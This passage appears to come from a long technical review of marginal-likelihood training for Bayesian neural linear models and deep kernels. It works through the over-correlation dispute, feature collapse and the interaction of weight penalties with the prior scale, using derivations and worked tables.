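In 2017 Iwata and Ghahramani proposed a similar model and argued that its Bayesian inference could help reduce overfitting. Lotfi and colleagues cite this argument as an example of the mistaken impression that Occam's razor makes it safe to search over ever more models. They make the same criticism of MacKay's advice to look for new models with higher evidence when evidence and generalisation disagree.

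### What holds real networks back

Real networks can't give their features arbitrary values. If two training points have the same input but different targets, no feature map can reproduce both, and the residual keeps σ² positive. If the inputs are close but not identical, fitting different targets requires a steep function. In the Cubic Gap data, neighbouring inputs in a cluster are about 0.04 apart on average, and their noise typically differs by about 4. Fitting that noise would take slopes of around 100, while the slope of the true curve there is between 12 and 48.

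Using ReLU outputs as features, as Ober and Rasmussen do, restricts the prior only weakly. These features are never negative, so the prior covariance between two outputs is never negative either, whereas the rank-one optimum needs negative covariances between positive and negative targets. But one feature could match the positive targets and another the magnitudes of the negative ones. On the Cubic Gap data, the resulting rank-two prior loses only about 4.5 of the 49.5 log units, and σ² still goes to zero if it is not fixed.

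Fixing σ² makes the optimum finite, but the optimum still has rank one, so the prior still fits the noise in the targets. Setting a lower limit on σ² has much the same effect, because the estimate of σ² will fall to that limit if the network can fit the targets exactly.

Ober and Rasmussen also try putting a prior on the noise variance and averaging over it. If this prior is fixed, the marginal likelihood has an upper bound. In one version of their model, however, they also fit the parameters of the noise prior, and the bound disappears because the prior can concentrate near zero noise while α grows to compensate. They warn that this version risks overfitting, and they stop its training early based on the likelihood of held-out data. Early stopping can work well, but one of the main attractions of the marginal likelihood was that it needed no held-out data.

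A more general remedy is to restrict the set of priors. *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning* (2024) mentions limiting the range of the hyperparameters to ensure a maximum exists. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, keep a weight of 1 − ε on a prior chosen in advance and fit only the remaining ε to the data. In the treatment example, suppose the original prior is uniform and ε is 0.1. The fitted part becomes a point mass at 0.40 but has only 34% of the posterior probability. The rest stays with the original prior, so the posterior keeps much of its width.

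The usual remedy is a penalty, which amounts to a prior on the priors. Klebanov and colleagues object that most penalties are arbitrary because the result depends on how the model is parameterised. Penalties on network weights have this problem. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and intercepts of one hidden layer and halving the weights leading out of it changes the penalty but not the function. Ober and Rasmussen considered penalising θ, α and σ separately and in combination, and found a penalty on θ alone the most promising. The strength of this penalty, γ, also affects which features the network learns.

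Even with these measures, the networks in their benchmarks overfit. On a concrete-strength dataset, the penalised model with two hidden layers had a typical error of 2.29 on the training data and 4.82 on new data. With one hidden layer, the errors were 3.35 and 5.03. The second layer therefore reduced the error on new data slightly and the training error far more. Ober and Rasmussen expected overfitting to worsen with further layers, which might limit the method to small, shallow networks. Ober went further in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2022), concluding that it seems better to be as "fully Bayesian" as possible than to fit many parameters as hyperparameters.

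## Deep kernel learning: the over-correlation dispute and its experiments

Training a deep kernel on the marginal likelihood gives its network much of the freedom that led to the rank-one prior. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) argue that the objective makes the model correlate every training point with every other, and that the model can then overfit more than an ordinary network. Wilson and colleagues, who had introduced the method ten years earlier, replied in September 2025 that this argument leaves out a term. They are right about the term, which protects an ordinary kernel but is much less effective when a network can shape the kernel to fit the targets.

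### Why the data-fit term seems to drop out

Most kernels have an overall multiplier, the signal variance, which plays the same role as the prior scale α. Write K = αK̂ and σ² = ασ̂², so that K̂ describes the shape of the kernel and σ̂² is the noise variance relative to the signal variance. Apart from a constant, the log marginal likelihood is then

−yᵀ(K̂ + σ̂²I)⁻¹y/(2α) − (N/2) log α − ½ log|K̂ + σ̂²I|

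Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = yᵀ(K̂ + σ̂²I)⁻¹y/N

With this value of α, the data-fit term equals −N/2 for any kernel and any data. Ober and colleagues state this as a proposition and note that Moore and colleagues had essentially proved it in 2016. MacKay's update rules give the same value in the neural linear model. At their fixed point, the residuals contribute −(N − ν)/2 to the data fit and the size of the weights contributes −ν/2. The result requires a free noise variance. In the earlier two-point example, where σ² was fixed at 1, the data fit at the best α was −0.5 instead of −1.

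Once training has reached an optimum, the objective values of two kernels can differ only through the complexity term, (N/2) log α + ½ log|K̂ + σ̂²I|. Ober and colleagues argue that α cannot fall much without compromising the data fit, so training must mainly reduce the determinant. One way to do this is to correlate the outputs. Two outputs with unit variance and correlation c have a covariance matrix with determinant 1 − c², which is 1 for independent outputs and close to zero for strongly correlated ones. A flexible enough kernel could therefore raise the objective by correlating points that have no reason to be similar.

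They illustrate this with a one-dimensional dataset of 200 points. Their network has hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and two outputs, for a total of 5,352 weights and intercepts. An RBF kernel acts on the outputs. An ordinary RBF kernel gave a smooth fit, while the deep kernel gave a jagged one that extrapolated wildly. The same network trained on squared error for the same number of steps overfitted less than the deep kernel.

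In five runs from different random starts, the data-fit term settled near −100, as the proposition predicts for 200 points, and the final objective values differed mainly because of the complexity term. The ordinary kernel's correlations fell with distance, but the deep kernel's were close to 1 across the input range. A run with weaker correlations ended with a lower marginal likelihood. These results are direct evidence for the mechanism, though they come from a few runs on one small dataset. Training was also unstable, with large spikes in the objective, so the runs may not have reached the best attainable value.

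### Better objective values and worse predictions

Ober and colleagues next compared full-batch training, which uses all the data at every step, with minibatch training, which uses a small random subset. They used five standard regression datasets, each split 20 times into training and test data, and a Gaussian process with an ordinary kernel as a baseline. To save computation, they maximised a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood in the minibatch runs and in all runs on the three larger datasets. The bound summarises the data through a limited number of "inducing points".

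The table gives the deep kernel's objective per training point and the test log-likelihood, which is the average log density a model assigns to held-out targets. Higher is better for both.

| Dataset | Objective, full batch | Objective, minibatch | Test, full batch | Test, minibatch | Test, ordinary kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.47 | 0.47 | −67.55 | −1.12 | −0.33 |
| Energy | 3.01 | 1.21 | −2.63 | 1.22 | 0.15 |
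| Kin40K | 1.41 | 2.62 | 1.33 | 1.73 | 0.33 |
| Power | 0.57 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Protein | −0.32 | −0.35 | −1.86 | −1.29 | −1.00 |

On four of the five datasets, full-batch training reached a better objective value but a worse test score than minibatch training. On Kin40K, minibatch training did better on both. Ober and colleagues attribute this exception to low noise and a simple prediction task. Another possible reason is that they stopped full-batch training after at most 8,000 steps, which may have left the objective well short of its best value.

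The comparison is cleanest on Power and Protein, where both methods used the same kind of bound with 1,000 inducing points. On Boston and Energy, the full-batch figure is the exact log marginal likelihood, while the minibatch figure is a lower bound with only 100 inducing points. Some of the gap between the two figures may therefore come from the bound.

The damage was mostly to the uncertainty estimates. On Boston, the full-batch deep kernel fitted the training data almost perfectly, and its typical test error was 0.41 standard deviations of the targets, not far above the minibatch model's 0.35. But its test log-likelihood was −67.55, which, with errors of that size, means the model was often wrong by many times its predicted standard deviation.

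The evidence that deep kernels overfit more than ordinary networks is mixed. With full-batch training, the deep kernel had a worse test log-likelihood than the ordinary network on Energy, Power and Protein, but a better one on Kin40K and on Boston, where the ordinary network scored −132.41.

All the deep models in this comparison were trained with a small penalty on squared weights, but this did not prevent the overfitting. Ober explains in his thesis that such a penalty shrinks the features, but the kernel can undo this by shortening its length-scales in proportion.

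### Handwritten digits, faces and batch size

Ober and colleagues used 5,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST to separate the effect of the kernel from that of further training. They started with one pretrained network and continued training in three ways, all with full batches. Continuing ordinary training brought the loss close to zero without reducing test accuracy. Training the network and the kernel together also reached a low loss, but test accuracy fell. Fitting the kernel on top of a frozen network left the highest loss but gave the best test accuracy by a small margin. They suggest that an ordinary network has little left to gain once it classifies the training images correctly, whereas a deep kernel can still reduce its complexity term.

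They then varied the batch size on two larger image tasks, predicting age from the 23,708 face photographs in UTKFace and classifying the small images of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Training a deep kernel from scratch was unreliable on these tasks. With 50 features on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of chance. They therefore trained an ordinary network first, then fitted the kernel to its outputs, and finally trained both together. The table shows how the results changed when the batch size rose from 100 to 200 (UTKFace) or 500 (CIFAR-10). "Augmented" means that training also used randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images.

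| Task | Deep kernel, objective | Deep kernel, test log-likelihood | Ordinary network, test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 1.03 → 1.43 | −4.74 → −10.43 | −53.72 → −48.48 |
| UTKFace, augmented | 0.14 → 0.45 | −0.76 → −1.55 | −1.22 → −2.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 0 → about 0 | −1.13 → −1.45 | −2.30 → −2.88 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | −0.03 → −0.01 | −0.64 → −0.84 | −0.90 → −1.38 |

The deep kernel's largest change is in the first row, but it is also the least certain. Each figure is a mean over three runs, and the drop from −4.74 to −10.43 is less than twice its standard error. The typical error in predicted age fell slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 standard deviations. With augmented images the drop is smaller, from −0.76 to −1.55, but it is more than four times its standard error.

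Ober and colleagues conclude that deep kernel learning succeeds because minibatch randomness acts as a regulariser, and that the effect is stronger for deep kernels than for ordinary networks. The first row supports the comparison with ordinary networks, but the other three don't, because the ordinary network's score fell by more than the deep kernel's. The larger batches also changed more than the randomness. On CIFAR-10, each image appeared five times as often because the number of training steps stayed the same.

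The comparison with frozen networks is better evidence against the objective. In all four settings, continuing to train the pretrained network on the bound at the larger batch size raised the objective but gave a worse test log-likelihood than keeping the network frozen. With batches of 100, the continued training improved the test log-likelihood in all four. So training the weights on this objective can help for a while, but a higher final value doesn't guarantee better predictions.

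### The missing term

Wilson and colleagues begin their reply with a counterexample. In an ordinary RBF kernel, a very long length-scale makes all points almost perfectly correlated and brings the determinant close to zero. If the determinant alone decided what Gaussian processes learn, they would always learn very long length-scales and fit nearly straight lines. In practice they don't always do this, even on noiseless data.

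The explanation is that the best α depends on the kernel. Substituting it into the complexity term leaves

−(N/2) log[yᵀ(K̂ + σ̂²I)⁻¹y/N] − ½ log|K̂ + σ̂²I|

The first term still contains the targets, so it is a data-fit term. A kernel that strongly correlates points with very different targets needs a large α to explain the differences, which lowers the objective.

An earlier theorem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (Karvonen and Oates, 2022) supports the point about length-scales. It covers noise-free data and kernels that depend only on the difference between inputs, with only the length-scale fitted. Under mild conditions on the kernel, the length-scale that maximizes the likelihood is infinite if all the targets differ from the prior mean by the same constant, and finite otherwise. When it is infinite, the model puts all its predictive probability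 on a single value, even if it has seen only two data points. Fitting the signal variance as well does not remove this problem. Assuming some noise makes the predictions less sensitive to small changes in the data, but in the paper's numerical experiments a large enough assumed noise level produced an infinite length-scale even for targets that varied.

Ober and colleagues did qualify their original argument, writing that a kernel with enough freedom could correlate the points with little effect on the data fit. They did not show when this is possible. Wilson and colleagues say only that it is unclear whether a flexible kernel would strongly over-correlate the data. They do not show that it would not.

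Their reply contains no new experiments. They point to the many successful applications of deep kernels, which they say often work well with full batches, including on small datasets. They accept that results depend on training details, and that penalizing the weights or averaging over them may help. They also mention underfitting, which a conditional version of the marginal likelihood can reduce.

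Another of their examples is the variational autoencoder, a generative model that uses a bound on the marginal likelihood to train a decoder network with millions of weights. The comparison is weaker than it looks because an autoencoder has a separate draw from the prior for each training example, whereas all N targets in a regression problem share a single draw.

### A test with a linear kernel

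The simplest deep kernel is enough to test both arguments. Suppose the network has one output z(x) and the kernel is linear, so that K̂ = zzᵀ at the training inputs. This is a neural linear model with one feature. Scale z so that its N squared values add up to N, which makes the average prior variance α. The objective then depends on the network only through

a = (zᵀy)²/(‖z‖²‖y‖²)

which is the share of the targets' sum of squares that a multiple of z can explain. For this kernel, a is also the *kernel alignment*, a measure of similarity between the kernel matrix and yyᵀ. *Learning Kernels by Alignment for Multiclass Bayes Classification* (2026) gives its general definition for two-class problems.

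All non-zero outputs of this model have a correlation of 1 or −1, whatever the network does, and the determinant is the same for every z. The complexity term therefore can't distinguish a feature that matches the targets from an unrelated one, and only favours a smaller σ̂². The next table adds the term identified by Wilson and colleagues, for 100 data points with ‖y‖² = N. A total of zero corresponds to a model in which the targets are pure noise.

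| σ̂² | Complexity | Data fit, a = 0.5 | Total, a = 0.5 | Data fit, a = 1 | Total, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.3 | 34.2 | 31.9 | 230.8 | 228.4 |
| 0.01 | 225.7 | −195.6 | 30.0 | 230.3 | 455.9 |
| 0.0001 | 453.6 | −425.9 | 27.7 | 230.3 | 683.9 |

When the feature explains half of the targets' sum of squares, reducing σ̂² from 1 to 0.0001 improves the complexity term by about 456 units but worsens the data-fit term by about 460. The best σ̂² is therefore close to 1, and the objective has a finite maximum. So Wilson and colleagues are right that correlation alone doesn't improve the objective when the feature can't adapt to the targets.

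When the feature matches the targets exactly, the data-fit term hardly changes, so nothing offsets the gain from the complexity term and the total grows without limit. This is the same divergence as in the rank-one derivation with free noise variance.

Between these cases, the objective increases smoothly with alignment. At the best α and σ̂², the total for 100 data points is

49.5 log(1/(1 − a)) − ½ log a − 2.8

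provided that a is above 0.01, the average for an unrelated feature. (Below that, the best α is zero.) Each tenfold reduction in the unexplained share 1 − a adds about 114 log units. Since 1 − a is also the squared error of the best multiple of z, divided by ‖y‖², the marginal likelihood ranks networks in exactly the same order as ordinary least squares. In this model, averaging over the last-layer weight gives the network's own weights no extra protection against overfitting.

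A kernel with more features can spread its variance over several directions, but the rank-one result shows that doing so at the training inputs doesn't increase the marginal likelihood if one feature can match the targets. The outcome depends on whether the kernel can reach a high alignment by fitting noise. A network with thousands of weights and 200 data points may be able to, whereas an RBF kernel on the raw inputs usually can't because it has only a few adjustable parameters.

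The linear kernel also helps to explain the correlations near 1 in the toy problem. An RBF kernel can't produce negative correlations, so it can't copy the rank-one prior directly. But for a single network output z and a length-scale of 1, its formula can be rewritten as

exp(−(z − z′)²/2) = exp(−z²/2) exp(−z′²/2) (1 + zz′ + (zz′)²/2 + …)

For small z, this is approximately a constant feature plus a linear kernel. Suppose the targets lie between −2 and 2 and the network outputs z = 0.05y. Every correlation is then at least 0.98. With α = 400, however, the term αzz′ equals yy′, so functions drawn from the prior still vary in proportion to the targets. The model can therefore fit the data closely despite near-perfect correlation. The correlation curves alone don't show whether this happened in the toy problem. The alignment between K and the targets would be a better indication, but Ober and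 colleagues don't report it.

### Feature collapse and the condition on the targets

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, turned the over-correlation argument into a stronger proposition. They state that the marginal likelihood can become arbitrarily large if the network can map data points arbitrarily close together. In their informal proof, two points with the same features give K̂ two identical rows, so its determinant is zero. As σ̂² then approaches zero, the complexity term raises the objective without limit.

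The proof assumes that α is at its optimum and then treats it as if it no longer depended on the features. This is the omission that Wilson and colleagues describe, and it makes the proposition false without a condition on the targets. Two noise-free points show why. If their outputs have correlation c under K̂, and α takes its best value, the marginal likelihood is highest at

c = 2y₁y₂/(y₁² + y₂²)

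If both targets are 1, the best correlation is 1 and the objective has no upper limit. The best correlation is 0.994 for targets of 1 and 0.9, and 0.8 for targets of 1 and 0.5. In both of these cases, the objective has a finite maximum and falls to minus infinity as the correlation approaches 1. The formula doesn't include the inputs, so even two distant inputs should be perfectly correlated if their targets are equal and the network can produce that correlation.

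The same reasoning works for any number of points. If the network gives points i and j identical features, then yᵀ(K̂ + σ̂²I)⁻¹y is at least (yᵢ − yⱼ)²/(2σ̂²). Unless the two targets are equal, the data-fit term falls by (N/2) log(1/σ̂²) as σ̂² shrinks, apart from a constant. The determinant term rises by at most ((N − 1)/2) log(1/σ̂²), so the objective falls.

The proposition therefore holds only if points that are merged together have equal targets. More generally, the targets must have no component in the directions that the collapse removes from the kernel. Bringing points close together without merging them can also work for unequal targets, if the targets are a simple function of the small differences that remain. The features z = 0.05y are an example, because the objective grows without limit as the multiplier is reduced from 0.05 towards zero, provided that there are at least four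 points with different targets and the noise variance is free.

In regression with noisy measurements, exactly equal targets are rare, so either the network fits the noise or the objective stays finite. Classification meets the condition much more easily, because thousands of images share a label and a network can map each class to its own point. The usual objective for classification has a different likelihood, so the regression proof applies to it only by analogy. In a two-dimensional example with two classes, van Amersfoort and colleagues show an unconstrained network flattening the plane onto a line. The network maps a point far from both classes onto one of them, so the model would be confident about that point.

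They describe the objective as pushing such faraway points onto the features of the training data. But the marginal likelihood is computed only from the training points. It can reward the network for merging those points, while the features of other inputs depend on how the network extends the mapping.

Their main experiment trained on CIFAR-10 and measured whether the model was more uncertain about images of house numbers, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two unconstrained deep kernel models scored 0.498 and 0.876, although both classified about 94% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With a network designed to roughly preserve distances between inputs, the scores were 0.959 and 0.958. But that network also had a different architecture, and an ordinary classifier with the same architecture scored 0.932 without the constraint, so the experiment can't show how much of the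 improvement came from preserving distances. Every model was trained with batches of 128, so the experiment does show that minibatches alone don't prevent the failure.

### Later work

Ober and colleagues do not appear to have published a response to the 2025 reply. Ober's 2022 thesis repeats the original argument and adds that feature collapse is one way for a network to over-correlate its inputs. Other researchers still treat overfitting as a practical risk of deep kernels. *Deep Kernel Learning for Stratifying Glaucoma Trajectories* (2026) attributes the risk to the larger number of hyperparameters and recommends minibatches and additional regularisation.

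Sampling the network weights instead of maximising over them removed the overfitting in the toy problem. Another approach is to learn the features from many related tasks. Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2022), in *Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction*, observe that there is no clear consensus on how to train deep kernels. They train one feature map across thousands of small datasets to predict held-out points, and use the marginal likelihood only to fit the base kernel's few parameters to each dataset. On a benchmark of 157 new molecular tasks, their method predicted more accurately than deep kernels trained separately on each task.

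Zakirov and Tkačik (2025), in *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes*, use a similar method to predict the responses of cells in a mouse retina. They learn the features from 490 simulated tasks, freeze them, and then fit a linear layer and three kernel parameters to each of 86 real cells. They report better test log-likelihoods than with an ordinary RBF kernel. The same feature map has to work for all 490 sets of simulated targets, so it can't just copy one of them. But they fit the linear layer to each cell by maximising the marginal likelihood, so the kernel could still align to some extent with the noise in that cell's responses.

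## How regularisation strength and prior scale act on each other

The dispute over deep kernels was about correlations between training points, but uncertainty in a gap between those points depends on the feature values there. The rank-one derivation showed that two feature maps that agree at the training inputs have the same marginal likelihood, however much they differ in between.

When the training objective differs between two maps only in the penalty γ‖θ‖², it favours the map with smaller weights. How much this matters depends on both γ and the prior scale α. In some networks, γ and α act as a single parameter, and fitting α during training can cancel the penalty.

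### A feature confined to the gap

The Cubic Gap data allow a concrete example. Take a network with two hidden layers and give one of its features the form

g(x) = ReLU(½h ReLU(x + 2) − h ReLU(x))

where h is a positive number. This feature is zero up to x = −2, rises in a straight line to h at x = 0, falls back to zero at x = 2 and stays there. Since it is zero at all 100 training inputs, adding it leaves the marginal likelihood unchanged for any h. But it adds αh² to the prior variance at x = 0, and the data can't reduce that variance because they carry no information about the feature's last-layer weight.

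The feature changes the penalty because it requires two units in the first hidden layer. Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can change the penalty without changing the function. Under the scaling that minimises the penalty, the two units add (2 + √5)h, or about 4.24h, to ‖θ‖².

Suppose the prior should have a standard deviation of 20 in the middle of the gap, enough to allow for the extra term in Thakur and colleagues' second dataset. With α = 1, this requires h = 20 and adds a penalty of about 85γ log units, which is 847 at γ = 10, 8.5 at γ = 0.1 and 0.85 at γ = 0.01. The marginal likelihood does not change, so the best h is zero for any positive γ. In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps, often at a local optimum near its starting point. If the random starting weights produce a feature like this, it may remain after training when the penalty is weak.

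Few features are exactly zero at every training input. Suppose this one reaches zero at x = −2.5 and x = 2.5, with h = 20 and α = 1 as before. About 25 training inputs lie on its slopes, and its squared values there add up to about 133. With σ² = 9, the determinant lowers the log marginal likelihood by at most ½ log(1 + 133/9), or 1.4, and a better data fit may offset some of this decrease. So even without a penalty, such a feature can slightly lower the marginal likelihood.

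Preferring small weights also means preferring certain functions. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) defines the representation cost of a function as the smallest squared norm of any weights that produce it. *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs* (2022) extends this to objectives that, like the marginal likelihood, depend on the network only through its outputs at the training inputs. Among networks with the same outputs at those inputs, the penalty selects one whose weights have the smallest squared norm.

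For one input and one hidden layer, the squared norm that a function requires is easy to calculate. A unit that bends the function at x = t, changing its slope by c, adds at least 2|c|√(1 + t²) to the squared norm if the penalty includes intercepts. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023) credits Boursier and Flammarion, among others, with describing the required norm for functions of one variable. A feature that crosses the gap in a straight line needs no bends there, so crossing the gap adds nothing to the squared norm.

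The formula also shows a limit to the argument. The penalty is 2|c| for a bend at x = 0 and 6.3|c| for the same bend at x = 3. If fitting the data requires a change of slope somewhere between the clusters, the penalty is smallest in the middle of the gap. The penalty discourages bends that the fit doesn't need, but it may move necessary ones into the gap. A necessary bend adds little uncertainty, however, because the points on either side largely determine its size.

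### The case against all three objectives

In the workshop paper *Learned Uncertainty-Aware (LUNA) Bases for Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020) argued that a weight penalty discourages feature maps whose functions extrapolate in different ways, because such variety requires larger weights and does not increase the likelihood of the observed targets. In their longer revised paper, Thakur and colleagues apply this argument to each of the three ways of training the earlier layers.

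Under MAP training, the penalty works against variety. Maximum likelihood training has no penalty, but nothing in it encourages variety either, so the outcome depends on the random starting weights. Marginal likelihood training is expected to behave like MAP training when γ is clearly positive and like maximum likelihood when γ is close to zero. The predicted failure at exactly zero is a separate one, in which the features grow without limit.

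Maximum likelihood depends on the features only through the fitted combination Φw̃. A feature with a fitted weight of zero doesn't affect it, so a network may keep features left over from its random initialisation. But the marginal likelihood penalises extra features if they vary at the training inputs, so training on it with a small γ should make the variety of features depend somewhat less on the initialisation than maximum likelihood does.

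Thakur and colleagues first illustrate the problem with MAP training. At γ = 10, the functions they draw from the prior show no variation in the gap. At γ = 0, the initialisation they chose to show gives varied functions and a wide band in the gap, but they add that most other initialisations don't.

They then repeated the training from several random starts, using networks with hidden layers of 50 and 20 units. For each network they plotted functions drawn from the prior beside the posterior predictive. With MAP training at γ = 1, the prior was narrow every time. Marginal likelihood training, which they ran at γ = 0.1 and γ = 1 with a range of prior scales α, also gave narrow priors when γ was high or α was low. When γ was low or α was high, it sometimes gave expressive priors, depending on the random start.

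They also varied the size of the network, from 4 to 256 features and from one to four hidden layers. Adding features increased uncertainty in the gap more than adding layers did, but neither produced it consistently. The workshop paper had concluded that with a large number of features most optimal settings of θ give expressive priors, whereas the revised paper claims only that some restarts do.

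This evidence comes from one-dimensional data, and Thakur and colleagues judge the variety of the prior by looking at plots, without measuring it or counting how many starts succeeded. The plots also mix the overall size of the functions with the number of different shapes among them, and γ and α can affect both. The experiments support the direction of the effect but don't show how large it is or whether it is the same with many inputs.

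The accounts of these experiments also disagree about marginal likelihood training at γ = 1. According to the workshop paper, it fails to produce more uncertainty in the gap even when α is high, and Lorsung (2021) repeats this in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, a master's thesis about the same work. In the revised paper, a high enough α does produce more uncertainty there from some starting points. The mathematical relation between γ and α suggests a possible explanation.

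### One combined strength

Consider a ReLU feature map with k layers of weights and no intercepts, and leave out the constant feature as well. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number s multiplies every feature by sᵏ, because each layer contributes one factor of s. Now write θ = α^(−1/(2k)) η, where η is a rescaled set of weights. The features become

φ(x; θ) = α^(−1/2) φ(x; η)

so the prior covariance α φ(x; θ)ᵀφ(x′; θ) equals φ(x; η)ᵀφ(x′; η), and α has disappeared from the model. It reappears in the penalty:

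γ‖θ‖² = γα^(−1/k) ‖η‖²

For a given σ², training with strength γ and prior scale α therefore has the same optimum as training with strength γα^(−1/k) and prior scale 1. The covariances match at every input, including those in the gap, so the priors over functions are identical, and so are the posteriors.

Increasing α a hundredfold has the same effect as dividing γ by 10 when k = 2, but by only 3.2 when k = 4. The feature confined to the gap follows the k = 2 rule. To give the prior a standard deviation of S at x = 0, the feature must have height h = S/√α, which incurs a penalty of about 4.24γS/√α. For S = 20, the penalty is 8.5 log units both at γ = 1 with α = 100 and at γ = 0.1 with α = 1.

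This may explain the disagreement about high α. A network trained at γ = 1 needs a prior scale a hundred times as large to match one trained at γ = 0.1, so a value of α that was high enough at γ = 0.1 could easily have been too low at γ = 1. However, the rule describes the best solutions, and training from the same random start with different values of γ and α may still reach different solutions.

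Intercepts complicate the rule, but the Cubic Gap networks need them, because with one input and no intercepts, every ReLU feature is a straight line on each side of zero, whatever the network's depth. If all the weights shrink by a factor s, the intercepts in layer l must shrink by sˡ for the features to keep their shape. The effective penalty on those intercepts then has strength γα^(−l/k). For k = 2, a hundredfold increase in α reduces the strength tenfold for all the weights and the first-layer intercepts, and a hundredfold for the second-layer intercepts. The penalty no longer has a single combined strength, but a larger α still weakens every part of it.

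In MAP training, by contrast, α enters only in step two, when θ is already fixed. A larger α therefore multiplies every function drawn from the prior by the same factor, which widens the prior without adding new shapes.

### Fitting the prior scale as well

A larger α with smaller features can give the same prior at a lower penalty. If training also maximises over α, it can always improve the objective this way. The combined strength then tends to zero, and the objective approaches the best unpenalised marginal likelihood.

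Shrinking network weights and a growing prior scale α can reinforce each other under MacKay's update rule. The penalty shrinks the network weights, which makes the features smaller. The last-layer weights must then be larger to fit the same targets, so the update α = ‖m‖²/ν raises α. With a larger α, the network weights can shrink further, and the cycle repeats.

In the earlier two-point example, suppose both inputs are 1 and the feature comes from a network with two one-unit layers, each with weight t and no intercept. The feature is then t², and at γ = 1 the penalty is 2t². The marginal likelihood is highest when αt⁴ = 0.5, and for any α some t satisfies this.

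| α | t² | Log marginal likelihood | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −2.68 | 2.00 | −4.68 |
| 50 | 0.1 | −2.68 | 0.20 | −2.88 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | −2.68 | 0.02 | −2.70 |

The effect of a given γ depends on α. Setting both weights to zero gives an objective of −2.84. No other choice of t does better at α = 0.5 or α = 50, so the penalty reduces the prior to the zero function. At α = 5,000, the same penalty has almost no effect.

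It is unclear how far this happened in Ober and Rasmussen's experiments, because their summary of the penalised model lists α among the quantities fitted together with θ, but their description of the method names only θ and σ. They tuned separate penalties for the network's weights and intercepts, along with the learning rates and the number of training steps, up to 5,000.

Stopping early limits how far α can move. Suppose an optimiser works on log α and changes it by at most about 0.001 per step. In 5,000 steps it can raise α by a factor of about 150, which for k = 2 cuts the combined strength by a factor of 12. Steps ten times as large would remove the limit in practice. A tuned value of γ is therefore hard to interpret without the final value of α.

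Holding α fixed keeps a penalty on θ effective, but it can't replace that penalty. For one of their models with a prior on the noise variance, Ober and Rasmussen fixed α during each training run, chose it using validation data and put no penalty on θ. The combined strength is then zero for every α, because the network can rescale its features without penalty. Changing the prior scale of the last-layer weights changes where training starts, but not which priors the network can reach. The two-layer version nevertheless had the best average rank in log-likelihood on their standard benchmarks. They also tuned the noise prior and the length of training, so we can infer little about the role of α from this result.

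If α is free, the penalty can still have some effect only when another part of the objective discourages a large α. The constant feature can do this if its weight shares the other weights' prior scale. The network can't shrink a constant, so raising α widens the prior on the intercept and lowers the log marginal likelihood by about ½ log α once α is large. At the resulting optimum, the whole penalty γ‖θ‖² is at most k/2 log units for any γ.

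This leaves a much weaker penalty. Suppose k = 2 and, at the same α, one solution needs squared weights a hundred times as large as another's. After α has adjusted, its penalty is only about 4.6 log units larger, whereas copying the noise in the Cubic Gap data gained 49.5. Ober and Rasmussen gave the intercept its own prior variance, which removes even this weak penalty, because the other prior scale can then grow without affecting the intercept.

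A prior on α has a similar effect. If its log density behaves like −a log α for large α, with a > 0, the same hundredfold difference in squared weights carries a penalty of about 9.2a log units for k = 2. A uniform prior provides no protection unless it has an upper limit. Fixing α keeps the full penalty, but the prior scale is then no longer chosen by maximising the marginal likelihood.

Laplace approximations for whole networks have a related ambiguity of scale. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) explains that normalisation layers make the size of some features arbitrary.

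Cancelling the penalty isn't enough to make the prior expressive, because it returns training to the case where γ is close to zero. In that case, variety in the gap depends on the starting weights, and the features can fit the noise.

### Whether features grow without limit at γ = 0

The two-point example contradicts Thakur and colleagues' proposition that the features grow without bound without a penalty. We can see from their proof what goes wrong in general.

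Suppose α and σ² are fixed and the features grow by a factor c. For large c, the posterior mean m approaches the least-squares solution, which shrinks in proportion to 1/c, while the fit to the targets stays the same. The term −‖m‖²/(2α) therefore rises towards zero. This is the proof's basis for concluding that the objective also rises.

But the posterior covariance V also shrinks, and the proof omits the effect of this on the objective. With 20 learned features, as in the paper's networks, the correct term ½ log|V| falls by about 20 log c when c is large, or about 46 for each tenfold increase in c. The term −‖m‖²/(2α) can rise only to zero, so it can't gain more than its initial magnitude. Once c is large enough, the fall in ½ log|V| outweighs this gain, and the objective decreases without limit. This holds whenever ΦᵀΦ is invertible, which the proposition assumes.

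The formula printed in the paper has −½ log|V| instead, and with that sign the determinant adds 20 log c. The proposition therefore holds for the printed objective, but mainly because of a term that does not appear in the proof. The next table shows both versions for the two-point example, with α = 0.5 and σ² = 1.

| Factor c | −m²/(2α) | Correct objective | Objective with the printed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
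| 1 | −0.25 | −2.68 | −1.30 |
| 10 | −0.01 | −4.16 | 1.15 |
| 100 | −0.0001 | −6.44 | 3.46 |

The shrinking weight contributes at most 0.25, and the determinant accounts for nearly all of the rest. The printed version also can't be a log marginal likelihood. With two data points and a noise variance of 1, the density can't exceed 1/(2π), so its logarithm can't exceed −1.84, but all three values in the last column are above that limit.

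If α is also free, the features can grow while α shrinks to compensate, leaving the marginal likelihood unchanged. The scale of the features may therefore drift during training, but the objective does not push it upwards.

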